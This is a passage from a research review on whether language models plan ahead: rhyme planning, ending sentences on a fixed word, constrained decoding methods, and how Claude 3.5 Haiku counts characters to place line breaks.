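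Maar and colleagues studied how the end of the first line influences the words of the second in Gemma2 9B. Most of this influence passes through the two heads mentioned earlier, which attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second. In one couplet, the model normally wrote "enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick", but steering toward "-ain" made it prefer "sun and rain". When the researchers gave only those two heads the outputs they would have had under steering, they reproduced most of the shift, from 59 to 93 percent across the four couplets they analyzed. Later feed-forward layers then turn the sound into particular words.

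These heads attend to the rhyme throughout the line, but they contribute much to the next token only at certain points, usually near the end. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 also uses the rhyme late, but it attends back to the first line only as the end approaches.

Even the models that use the line break can also get the rhyme from elsewhere. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma3 27B's attention to either the line break or the last word of the first line, the model could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme well. It did badly only when they blocked both, though it prepared best when it could use both. Steering at the line break is somewhat weaker, perhaps because the original rhyme can still reach the second line directly from the last word.

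### Why only some models use the line break

Size alone doesn't explain which models store a usable rhyme at the line break. Gemma2 9B does, even though the larger Llama-3.1 70B does not. Within the Gemma-3 family, the 27B model has the ability but the 12B model lacks it.

Tokenization alone doesn't seem to explain why Gemma-3 27B uses the line break. Gemma has a separate token for the line break after a comma, while Qwen and Llama merge the two, but the smaller Gemma-3 models have the same tokens as the 27B model and still don't use the line break. The examples that Maar and colleagues print have no comma at the end of the first line, and steering there was still weak in Qwen and Llama. Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes Gemma-3 27B.

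Maar and colleagues found independent evidence in Gemma2 9B that the line break has a special role. A feature for words rhyming with "night" is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when there is nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming words but not to the line break that follows.

The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this pattern less neatly than it first appears. Lindsey and colleagues steered features for whole words, such as "green", at different positions, and this had an effect only at the line break. But their graph also shows features for the *sound*, starting at the end of "grab it". Maar and colleagues point out that the Haiku study did not analyze the activity at the last word of the first line. Steering the sound there might have changed Haiku's rhyme too, as it did in every open model.

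### Improvising a rhyme, planning a program

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to the tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They examined the prediction of every word and found no feature that met their criteria for planning.

The circuit behind "habit" contained one group of features for sounds like "et" and another for compulsion, which responds to phrases like "had to grab". Features that point to "habit" affected the output only at the last step. It seems that the sound and the idea of compulsion combined there to produce a word that fits both. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise in just this way. This is only one couplet, but it shows that a model can end on a sensible rhyme without having chosen it in advance.

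The same model seemed to plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues took 60 problems that the tuned model solves from a standard set of short Python problems, and described three cases in detail. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. To add a sorting rule, the model has to write a comma after the name of the list. A feature pointing to "1" was already active by then. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared. In another case, suppressing a feature for "sort" made the model start a different program, which failed the tests.

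These are plausible cases of backward planning, since a comma is only useful if something follows it. The third case is more doubtful. The model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, whose formula is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, and the researchers trace a plan for the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find". If the task was worded in the usual way, as "find the nth tetrahedral number", the model had not yet read what it was supposed to find, so the feature can hardly have been a plan for the formula, even though suppressing the feature removed the formula.

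Nainani and colleagues conclude that Gemma-2-2B switches between planning and improvisation, even from one token to the next. They also report that the base model solved the improvised tasks as consistently as the tuned one but did worse on those that involved planning. They take this as a sign that tuning refines an existing ability.

### A replication that moved

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) aimed to repeat the Haiku experiment on open models with open transcoders. ("Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for an early decision that the model does not later correct.) It used the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each prompt was a four-line poem with the last line left for the model to finish, such as one ending "She wandered in the dark about / And found a hidden passage".

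Jacopin suppressed the features for the expected rhyme, injected a feature for another word, and repeated this at each position. When the injected word was "around", its probability stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it jumped to 0.457. The spike looked like the one in Haiku, and the first version of the paper presented it as a replication.

But Haiku's spike was at the line break, with the whole second line still to come, while Jacopin's was at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the word in question. A feature that promotes "around" should have its strongest effect there, whether or not the model plans. By Nainani and colleagues' criteria, an effect that appears only just before the target is improvisation.

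In July 2026, Jacopin added a correction saying that further experiments had shown the line break to be "causally inert" in both models, meaning that the same intervention has no effect there. Jacopin now claims to have replicated only the finding that a single position matters. The data from these experiments are not yet published, but the conclusion agrees with the other studies, none of which found a clear effect at the line break in a model this small.

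The paper also compares its own 70 percent with the 70 percent from Haiku, but these numbers measure different things. In Haiku, 70 percent of the lines ended on the injected word. In Gemma 2 2B, 70 percent is the share of combinations of prompt and word (95 of 136) in which the injected word's probability was highest when the injection was at the final token. That probability could still be extremely low, and it reached 10 percent in only nine of the 136 combinations.

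### Steering that failed and steering that worked

Before using transcoder features, Jacopin tried six other ways of changing the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and none produced the target word. One used the difference between average activity for two rhyme groups, much as Maar and colleagues did. Another replaced the entire hidden state, as Ma and Rui did. The steering method itself seemed to work, because a vector for the difference between France and Germany could change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Berlin". Jacopin concluded that these six methods cannot detect planning.

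This failure conflicts with the success of similar methods elsewhere. Maar and colleagues steered the rhyme in all 23 of their models, some with only 1 billion parameters. Ma and Rui switched the rhyme 37 percent of the time in Gemma-3 1B by patching at the last word. So the failure can't be due to size alone or to such methods being generally unable to affect rhymes.

Jacopin gives two possible explanations for the conflict. First, Jacopin's tests counted a success only if one particular word became the model's top prediction, so a large rise in that word's probability could still count as a failure. Second, Maar and colleagues counted any word with the right sound. If the target was "chair" and the model wrote "stair", they would have recorded a success and Jacopin a failure.

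The other reason is that the six methods added the new rhyme without suppressing the old one. This explanation is less convincing for the two methods that resemble the successful ones, because subtracting one group's average from another's already pushes against the old rhyme, and replacing a whole state removes whatever that state contained.

Where the intervention is made may matter more. Maar and colleagues intervened at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Jacopin intervened at what the paper originally called the "planning site", which meant the final token of the prompt in one experiment and apparently an earlier token in another. If the failed attempts were at the final token, the model could still read the old rhyme from the last word of the previous line. A direct test would steer Gemma 2 2B at that word and count all rhymes in the target family.

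Jacopin also suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme, because Gemma 2 2B, which has 26, rhymes better. But the two models differ in many other ways. Ma and Rui could redirect the rhyme of a 1B Llama model 59 percent of the time by patching the last word. At least in their prompts, the smaller model carried the rhyme through to the end of the line.

### A remembered sound or a planned word

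Much of the disagreement about rhymes concerns what a model must represent before we call it a plan. After reading "brick", a model can store that the next line should end in "-ick". Maar and colleagues call this forward planning, because the model's state encodes a property of a later word and changing that state changes the word. Ma and Rui say most of the same models simply use the last word throughout. Nainani and colleagues require a feature that points to a particular future token, so a stored sound would not be enough.

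A stored sound is closer to a requirement than to a plan. It specifies what would count as a rhyme, much as the word "apple" in a request specifies what would count as success, and every model that rhymes on purpose must have access to it in some form. The sound becomes part of a plan if the model uses it to choose earlier words. The model could do this without having chosen the last word, for example by writing "golden" because several words for golden things end in "-ight". The important evidence is therefore whether the middle of the line changes to suit the ending, and the open models show at most a modest effect of this kind.

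The Haiku result is stronger because the features stood for particular words. In the nearest test on open models, a small one, Maar and colleagues steered Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B at the line break toward either "light" or "night". The two words rhyme, so a stored sound could not distinguish them. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in the 9B model and 50 percent in the 27B model, less than its effect on whole rhyme families. The researchers suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge as models grow. But they used a single test line, and they derived their steering vectors from lines written to suggest one of the two words, so the vectors may have encoded a theme such as darkness as well as a word.

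The number of available rhymes may also affect whether a model plans ahead. Many words end in "-ight", such as "night", "light", "bright" and "sight", so a writer can fairly safely start the line and look for a rhyme later. Very few words rhyme with "grab it", so a model that waits until the last moment is more likely to find that neither "rabbit" nor "habit" fits, and it has more to gain from choosing early. The large tests on open models relied heavily on common rhymes, which may have made planning look rarer than it is. Researchers could check this by giving the same model some first lines with many possible rhymes and others with only one or two.

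## Writing a sentence that must end in a given word

A model that writes a rhyme can use any last word with the right sound. When a user specifies the last word, the model can choose only the words before it. In a popular informal test of this ability, users ask a model for ten sentences that end in "apple".

The GitHub user justinledwards (2024) posted a typical failure in *Phi-3-128k chat about apples*. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, wrote ten sentences that mention apples, and none ended in "apple". The first was "After a long day of work, I enjoy a refreshing glass of apple juice."

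The ten sentences went wrong in different ways. In the first, after the words "a refreshing glass of", the sentence could not end at "apple". In four of the others, the earlier words had led to a good place to end, and the sentence would have passed if the model had put a full stop straight after "apple". In one of these, children "had to catch an apple thrown from a distance".

Phi-3 then claimed that all ten sentences ended in "apple". When the user asked for the last word of each, it got only three right, and it gave "doctor" for a sentence that ended in "eating". So the model couldn't reliably find the end of a sentence already in its context. A model with this problem could fail the test even if it were good at planning.

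Much stronger models also have trouble locating items by counting back from the end of a text. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that models retrieve list items much less accurately when counting from the end than from the start. Given two lines of code, Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last line most of the time. These tests involve reading rather than writing, but a model has to read its own draft to check it.

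The Phi-3 chat is a single anecdote. The model's later answers may also have been worse because it was continuing a conversation full of its own false claims.

### Twelve answers to the same request

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) examines why language models give such similar answers to open-ended requests. It includes a slightly larger sample of twelve answers to "Write a sentence where the last word is 'apple'", one from each of four open models at each of three training stages.

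| Model | Answers ending in "apple" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 3 of 3 | "She reached into the basket to grab a fresh apple." |
| OLMo 3 32B | 3 of 3 | "For her afternoon snack, she decided to eat a crisp green apple." |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0 of 3 | "She wanted an apple for lunch." |
| Tulu 3 70B | 3 of 3 | "She reached into the grocery bag and pulled out an apple." |

Two of the three failures again continued past a point where the sentence could have ended, since "She wanted an apple" is already complete. The third, "This apple looks a little too round", used the word too early. One answer per checkpoint is too few to estimate any model's success rate reliably, but the results show that fairly small open models can pass.

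A pass shows only that the sentence ended in the requested word. To test whether the earlier words led up to it, someone could use the method that Maar and colleagues applied to rhymes, which removes the last word and the original request and has a model fill the gap. The model would probably complete "She decided to eat a crisp, juicy" with "apple" quite often. "She reached into the grocery bag and pulled out an" could end in many other words, although "an" narrows the choice.

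### Chance, tokens and familiar sentences

Few English sentences end in "apple", but a model asked for one could still pass by luck. The request mentions the word, which makes the model likely to write about an apple. English sentences often end with the object of the verb, and people in example sentences mostly pick or eat apples. A fairer baseline than the rate in ordinary English would be how often the same model ends on "apple" when asked for a sentence *about* an apple.

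"Because" is a much harder word to end a sentence with than "apple", since more words normally follow it. But a model could learn to write "The last word on the page was because" and reuse that frame for any word. Success with many end words would be more convincing evidence of planning if the sentences leading up to them also differed.

Asking for ten sentences makes the test stricter if all ten must pass. A model that succeeds on each sentence 90 percent of the time would complete the whole list about 35 percent of the time if its successes were independent. They probably aren't, because the model can see its earlier sentences and may repeat their structure. One answer with ten sentences is therefore less informative than ten separate answers.

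Tokenization complicates the task. Many models have a single token for a common word such as "apple", but a rarer word may take several, so the model has to start the word at the right time and then finish it. "Apple" and "apples" may also have separate tokens with very similar meanings. When the user asked Phi-3 for just one sentence, it ended the sentence with "ripe apples". In a list of ten sentences, the end-of-sequence token comes only after the last one, so the model has to end each of the other nine with a full stop or a line break in the right place.

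A model might also repeat a sentence it saw in training. Models have probably seen this request before, because Fortier and colleagues took their prompts from a collection of real user queries. According to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which introduced the collection, the queries came from conversations with GPT-4 models. Several of the twelve answers are also near-copies of one another. Two versions of OLMo 3 32B began "For her afternoon snack, she decided to eat a crisp", and three answers from other models began "She reached".

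Similar answers aren't necessarily memorized, though. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim that models give unusually uniform answers and found that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this. Any two short sentences that end in "apple" are bound to have a lot in common.

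Fortier and colleagues also used metaphors to test what a model can learn from a single training example. They fine-tuned a Llama model on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics. When the metaphor used a comparison the model already favoured, such as time as a river, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 percent of its later answers. The model never adopted a comparison of time to a sandwich from one example, although five to seven repetitions could teach it. If apple sentences behave similarly, a few examples in the training data would strengthen a habit the model already had. The model would then produce "crisp, juicy apple" from that habit, rather than by copying a sentence or working one out for the occasion.

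### What benchmarks measure

Two benchmarks from 2023 include requests like this in a form that a program can check. IFEval, by Zhou and colleagues, has 25 types of instruction, one of which is to end the response with an exact phrase. This is easier than the apple test because the phrase can be its own sentence. A model can write anything and then add "Is there anything else I can help with?" without preparing for it. COLLIE, by Yao and colleagues, is closer to the apple test. It uses a formal grammar to build constraints, some of which require a given word at a given position or at the end of a sentence.

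The program matters because language models were poor at judging whether a response met such constraints. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) had models choose the better of two responses, with constraints that included ending on the word "consequence". GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing across all the lexical constraints, even with improved prompting.

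More recent work covers current models but asks for something different. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 types of constraint, all checked by program. Three types involve the last words of sentences:

- The last words must begin with letters that spell a hidden word such as "STORM".
- The last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next.
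- Every sentence must end in a different word.

In all three, the model chooses the words itself, so the tasks are closer to rhyming than to the apple test. Grok 4.1 satisfied the hidden-word constraint only 0.2 percent of the time, even when the prompt had no other constraint. GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, satisfied 98.4 percent of single constraints across all types. Assuming the prompts covered the 36 types evenly, it would have passed the three end-word types at least about 81 percent of the time on average, even if all its failures were on those types.

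Adding constraints quickly makes complete success rare. When a prompt had eight constraints, the models met each one about 41 percent of the time but all eight only 5.7 percent of the time. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting several constraints is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each. A model that ends a sentence with "apple" 95 percent of the time and writes exactly ten words 80 percent of the time would then do both about 76 percent of the time.

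These results don't isolate the effect of written reasoning, which should help a lot with end words because a model can draft a sentence and check it. The nearest comparison is *Don't Say It!* (2026), in which models played Taboo, a game of describing a word without using certain related words. The open model gpt-oss-20b followed the rules 97.4 percent of the time with reasoning and 72.2 percent without it. Avoiding a word is simpler than ending on one, because a model can follow the rule at each step without planning the rest of the sentence.

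Vasileva also found that models could handle no more constraints when they planned before writing. They could handle one or two more when they were allowed to correct their answers or try five times. So the benefit of reasoning may come more from checking drafts than from planning them.

None of these studies measures how often a current model ends a sentence on a specified word, with and without reasoning. The results for small open models and for GPT-5.5 suggest that models no longer have much trouble with common nouns. But a proper test would need many end words, a baseline without the request, and reasoning switched off in half the trials.

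### Writing from the last word backward

The request can be much easier if the software supplies the last word before the model writes the rest. This *end-word seeding* is an old idea in poetry generation. Ghazvininejad and colleagues used it in *Generating Topical Poetry* (2016), in a system that writes sonnets about a topic chosen by the user:

1. It collects words related to the topic and looks up their pronunciation.
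2. It picks pairs that rhyme and places them at the ends of the lines.
3. It builds a network of all the word sequences that fit the metre and contain those end words.
4. A neural language model searches the network for a fluent path.

The language model in the last step generates the poem in reverse, starting from the final rhyme word, so it has each line's end word in its context before it writes the rest of the line. If it wrote forward, it would choose most of a line without taking the fixed end word into account, and the word might fit badly.

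Reverse writing loses nothing in principle, because the chain rule works in either direction:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

A reverse model that has to end a sentence with "apple" starts with "apple" and a full stop, then predicts the word before them. Predicting "an" doesn't require looking ahead, because "apple" is already in the prompt. Reversing the answers made the path-star task easy in a similar way. But a reverse model would have to plan if the sentence also had to *begin* with a particular word.

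In this poetry system, the rhyme and metre come from the search procedure, and the neural network contributes only fluency. *Constraints First* (2023) takes this division further. It extracts short word sequences from books and labels each as coming from the beginning, middle or end of a sentence. A constraint solver joins them into sentences that meet every requirement, and a language model only ranks the finished sentences. This method can produce correct sentences even if the language model cannot plan.

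### Filling the gap

*Infilling* shows the model the text on both sides of a gap and has it fill the gap, still writing from left to right. During training, software cuts a text into a beginning, a middle and an end, marks the pieces with special tokens, and moves the middle to the back. The model then learns to write the middle with the other two pieces in its context. To get a sentence that ends in "apple", a user supplies "She ate" as the beginning and "apple." as the end.

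The software guarantees the last word, but the model still has to plan a little, because the middle must end where "apple" can follow. If it writes "a bowl of soup" and stops, the text will read "She ate a bowl of soup apple." The program that checks the last word would pass this sentence, so a success rate for infilling is of little use unless someone also measures whether the sentences make sense.

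*Text diffusion* models start from a corrupted version of the whole text and repair it over several rounds. In the most common design, every position begins as a blank. The model estimates a distribution for each blank from all the words filled in so far, on both sides, and fills some of them in each round. Suppose the software fixes the last word:

| Round | Text |
|---|---|
| Start | ___ ___ ___ apple. |
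| 1 | ___ ___ an apple. |
| 2 | ___ ate an apple. |
| 3 | She ate an apple. |

The order in this example is invented, and a real model might fill in "She" first. "An" is easy to predict in the first round because "apple" is already in the model's input, whereas a left-to-right model would have to estimate which words might lead to "apple". The software sets the number of blanks, so it partly determines the sentence's length. The basic design cannot change a word after filling it in, though other designs can.

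Fixing a token works when the constraint specifies a word and its position. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method for constraints on the text as a whole. After each round, the method changes the model's distributions just enough that the most likely text meets the constraint.

Suppose the model gives "pie" a probability of 0.6 in the last position, "apple" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. By the measure that Cardei and colleagues use, the smallest adjustment that makes "apple" the top choice splits their combined 0.9 almost equally, giving "apple" just over 0.45 and "pie" just under. Later rounds can then fit the remaining words to "apple". For constraints without such a simple solution, the method searches for an adjustment step by step, increasing the penalty for violations until the text complies.

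Cardei and colleagues tested this on requests adapted from COLLIE, such as writing a sentence whose third-to-last word is "mankind". Their method never violated the constraint. Without it, the underlying diffusion model failed 97.5 percent of the time. Versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B failed 94 to 98 percent of the time, even after training on instructions.

The largest conventional language model that Cardei and colleagues tested had a billion parameters, which is too small to support their conclusion that such models have a "fundamental limitation" at this task. The plain diffusion model failed as often as the others, so the comparison doesn't show that diffusion models plan well on their own either. The added procedure alone put "mankind" in the correct position, while the diffusion model was able to fit the surrounding words to it from both directions.

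### Showing the model its future

Another approach changes the training text but not the architecture. In *Looking Beyond the Next Token* (2025), Thankaraj and colleagues copy a passage from later in a training text to an earlier point, between two special markers. The model learns to continue the text toward that passage. After training, a user can write a goal between the markers, or the model can generate one itself, and the model then writes toward it.

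The method adds a small step, inserting the target words into the model's context, and the model does nearly everything else needed to reach them. It can still miss the target, because nothing forces it to write those words again. The plan is explicit in Maar and colleagues' sense, because the target is text in the context.

In the path-star task, the first step is hard to learn under teacher forcing, but it becomes easier if the training text shows a later part of the path before that step. Thankaraj and colleagues report that models trained this way solved path-star graphs that ordinarily trained models fail to solve.

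An ordinary request to "end in apple" also puts the last word in the context. But most training text doesn't state its last word in advance. This method trains the model on a great many texts that do, which gives it more practice at writing toward a given word.

### Weighting each word by its chance of success

Guided decoding changes how the software picks tokens without changing the model. It applies the conditioning formula with an estimate of the success probability after each token, and the results depend on where that estimate comes from.

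Ctrl-G, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler type of language model that moves between a limited number of states, each with its own word probabilities. Researchers first train it to imitate the large model's output. Because its next state depends only on its current one, it can calculate the chance of a distant word exactly. Let $b_k(z)$ be the probability that "apple" appears $k$ words after a position whose state is $z$. Then

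$$b_0(z) = P(\text{apple} \mid z), \qquad b_k(z) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z)\, b_{k-1}(z')$$

The calculation starts at the end of the sentence and works backward, one word at a time. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of words left, rather than exponentially as it would for the large model. Ctrl-G also uses an automaton that tracks which parts of a constraint the text has met so far, so it can handle combinations of required words, positions and lengths.

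The small model and the automaton do the backward planning here. The large model supplies the ordinary probabilities and doesn't need any representation of "apple". The method guarantees the ending, but if the small model imitates the large one badly, the method will favour awkward ways of reaching that ending.

*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, which Zhao and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, can correct for poor estimates. It extends many partial sentences at once, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the others. A learned function, the "twist", estimates how promising each one is.

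Take the earlier example, in which "She ate" continues with "her", "lunch" or "an". Their ordinary probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their true chances of leading to "apple" are 0.02, 0 and 0.5. Suppose the twist is wrong and estimates 0.04 for "her" and 0.25 for "an". With 1,000 partial sentences, the procedure goes like this:

1. The model adds a word to each in the ordinary way, producing about 600 with "her", 300 with "lunch" and 100 with "an".
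2. The software multiplies these counts by the estimates, which gives 24, 0 and 25, and draws 1,000 new copies in those proportions. About 490 now have "her" and 510 have "an".
3. The model finishes the sentences. To keep the example short, assume that the software doesn't intervene again. About 10 of the sentences with "her" end in "apple", and about 255 of those with "an".
4. The software discards the rest and divides each survivor's weight by the estimate that helped it through. A sentence with "her" counts for 1/0.04, or 25, and one with "an" for 1/0.25, or 4.

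The total weight is about 245 for "her" and 1,020 for "an", or 19 and 81 percent. These are the shares the conditioning formula gives with the correct success probabilities, even though the twist's estimates were wrong for both words. Those estimates, used directly in the formula, gave "an" only 51 percent.

The correction takes extra computation because only about 265 of the 1,000 sentences remain in this example. A worse twist or a rarer ending would leave fewer, and if too few remain, the final shares become unreliable.

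Someone can also write the procedure as a program for one request. *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025) includes programs that have a model write a sentence one word at a time and reject the sentence if it reaches the word limit without closing punctuation. Some also give the model a running count of the words so far. The program does the counting and checking, and the model has to choose words that make sense.

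### The cost in fluency

A forced ending can make a sentence worse. Researchers often measure this with *perplexity*, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. Cardei and colleagues report perplexity for their own method and for two that guide GPT-2. FUDGE weights tokens by a learned estimate of success, and PPLM adjusts the model's hidden states during generation. Only the first row of the table covers placing a word at a fixed position, while the other rows cover keeping a toxicity score below 0.25.

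| Method | Mean perplexity | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained diffusion, word position | 21.9 → 26.6 | 97.5% → 0% |
| Constrained diffusion, toxicity | 46.7 → 61.6 | 32.1% → 0% |
| GPT-2 with PPLM, toxicity | 18.8 → 46.4 | 33.2% → 16.1% |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, weaker setting, toxicity | 18.8 → 26.5 | 33.2% → 31.5% |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, stronger setting, toxicity | 18.8 → 81.8 | 33.2% → 30.6% |

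For the fixed word, perplexity rose modestly, and the ranges given by the reported margins of error (2.0 before and 4.1 after) overlap. In the toxicity comparison, FUDGE raised perplexity sharply and barely reduced toxicity. However, its median perplexity at the stronger setting was only 19.2, compared with 18.0 for plain GPT-2, so a small number of very strange texts must account for most of the rise. Avoiding toxicity is also a different kind of constraint from ending on a given word, so we can't tell from these results how well FUDGE would write a sentence that must end in "apple".

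Perplexity is an imperfect guide. Part of the increase may be unavoidable, because a sentence with "mankind" third from the end is unusual however well it is written. A language model that judged the coherence of the diffusion model's sentences scored them higher with the constraint (65.1) than without it (34.8). Forcing a word into place seems unlikely to have improved the prose that much, so the judge may have given sentences higher scores for following the prompt.

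Adding a procedure can reduce compliance if the model already follows the request well. In the Taboo experiment, blocking the forbidden words during decoding helped gpt-oss-20b when its reasoning was off. With reasoning on, the model followed the rules 97.4 percent of the time with instructions in the prompt alone, but 92.3 and 87.1 percent of the time under two versions of the block. In the lower-scoring version, the model more often said the word it was supposed to describe.

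## How a model tracks how much text is left

A model that has selected "apple" as its last word can still produce it too early or too late. To end a text at a set length, the model has to give the end-of-sequence token a high probability at one position and a low probability at every earlier position. Its hidden states must therefore contain some record of how long the text already is.

### Why stopping on target needs a count

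Suppose a writer keeps no count at all and stops after each word with a probability of 1 percent. The texts will be 100 words long on average. But a text of exactly 100 words requires 99 decisions to continue, followed by one to stop:

$$0.99^{99} \times 0.01 \approx 0.0037$$

If a text has a 1 percent chance of ending after each word, its average length is 100 words, but its most likely length is one word. Only about 0.4 percent of such texts have exactly 100 words, and only about 8 percent have between 90 and 110. Nearly 10 percent end within the first ten words, and 13 percent run past 200.

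More generally, let $h_i$ be the chance of stopping after word $i$, if the text has got that far. The probability of a text of exactly $n$ words is

$$P(N = n) = h_n \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} (1 - h_i)$$

For the probability of stopping at word $n$ to be close to one, $h_i$, the chance of stopping after word $i$ once the text has reached it, must stay close to zero until word $n$ and then jump to nearly one. Even small chances of stopping early add up. A writer who always stops on reaching word 100, but has a 1 percent chance of stopping after each earlier word, gets to word 100 only 37 percent of the time.

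Even a rough count helps a lot. If the writer stops when an internal count reaches 100, and the count's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of five words, the text has exactly 100 words about 8 percent of the time. That is more than 20 times as often as with no count. For the text to have exactly 100 words 90 percent of the time, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.3 words.

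For many texts, a model doesn't need to count how much is left because the content shows where to stop. A model that lists the numbers from 1 to 20 can stop after "20", and a model that answers a question can stop once the answer is complete.

### Line breaks as a small version of the problem

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and a model that continues such a text has to put the line breaks in the right places. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Haiku is the Anthropic model that completed the "grab it" couplet.

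Keeping lines within a fixed width is harder for a model than for a person, who can see the edge of the page. Tokens come without character counts, and the model has to infer the line width from where earlier lines ended. Gurnee and colleagues give a pair of texts with a width of 50 characters. In one, the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word is "aluminum", which would take the line to 51 characters, so the model should break the line first. In the other text, the atomic number is 50, so the next word is "tin", which fits on the line.

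To test this on a larger scale, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Adding up the characters

Each token's vector contains information about the token's length in characters. In the network's first layer, five attention heads use this information to estimate how many characters are in the line.

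Each of these heads attends only to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then starts to spread its attention over recent tokens. The attention still on the line break therefore reflects how many tokens have passed, and the head in effect multiplies that number by four, roughly the average length of a token in characters. It also corrects for recent tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

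Each head alone gives a crude estimate, but the heads switch over at different distances, so their sum is much more accurate. The five heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. With the second layer included, 11 heads reach 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, a little like a helix, which lies mostly in six dimensions. A linear probe on the hidden states still predicts the count very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the averages don't lie on a straight line. Ten features each cover part of the curve, with one active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows, so the model seems to distinguish short counts more finely than long ones.

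The curve lets the model represent 150 distinguishable values with vectors of about the same size, because neighbouring counts can point in clearly different directions. On a straight line, the model would need either very large numbers or very small gaps between neighbours.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The model also needs the width of the line that just ended, which the hidden states at line breaks contain. Several attention heads, which the researchers call *boundary heads*, compare this width with the current count.

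An attention head attends to an earlier token when a vector computed from the current token matches one computed from the earlier token. A simplified version with a circle shows how this can measure the space left. Put the count $c$ at the angle $ac$ on the circle and the line width $w$ at the angle $aw$, where $a$ is a small constant. If the head turns the count's vector by a further angle $ad$ before comparing the two, the match is

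$$\cos\big(a(c + d - w)\big)$$

This is largest when exactly $d$ characters are left ($w - c = d$). The same head works for any line width. If the count and the width were plain numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing, so it would not show when the edge was close.

Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but its boundary heads turn it in this way, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. One head is not enough, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Three heads in the same layer respond most strongly at different distances, and their sum can distinguish all the distances that matter near the edge.

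### Does the next word fit?

The model also has to account for the length of the next word before writing it. In the feature circuit for the aluminum text, a feature that promotes "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching edge both feed into a third feature, which makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Similarly, in "an accountant", the expected noun determines the token before it.

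Late in the network, the model represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly independent directions, so a linear rule can determine whether the word is longer than the space. On real text, such a rule, derived from average states, ranked a position that needed a break above one that didn't 91 percent of the time. Some of the errors come from wrong guesses about the next word.

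An ideal model would add up the probabilities of all the next words that are too long to fit on the line and assign the total to the line break, just as the correct probability of "an" is the total for all the nouns that need it. Haiku seems instead to rely mainly on its best guess about the next word. The researchers compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and the two differed too much for Haiku to be simply moving probability from the long words to the line break.

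### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this count by setting the six dimensions that hold it to zero in one early layer. The model's loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere.

They then replaced the count at the end of the aluminum line by subtracting the average state for 42 characters and adding the average state for another number. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same kind of substitution worked for the number of characters left.

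They also disrupted the count by changing only the text. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attend to the symbol "@@", after which a line may start afresh. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the length of the lines, it drew some of the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most left the line break as the top prediction, and the few that disrupted it badly mostly looked like code.

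This is better causal evidence than most of the rhyming experiments provide, because the researchers could set the count to a chosen value and see the expected change. But the study doesn't establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles a long word made of several tokens.

Line-breaking requires very little planning. The model can break the line whenever the next word doesn't fit, so it never has to choose the early words of a line to suit the line's length. A passage of exactly 100 words requires more planning, because its last sentence has to end at word 100. The model can use a count to detect when that point is near, but it also has to use the count to decide what to say in the remaining words.

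### Attempts to find the count in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same count in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one was due. They also trained linear probes to estimate the number of characters since the last break.

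| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 |
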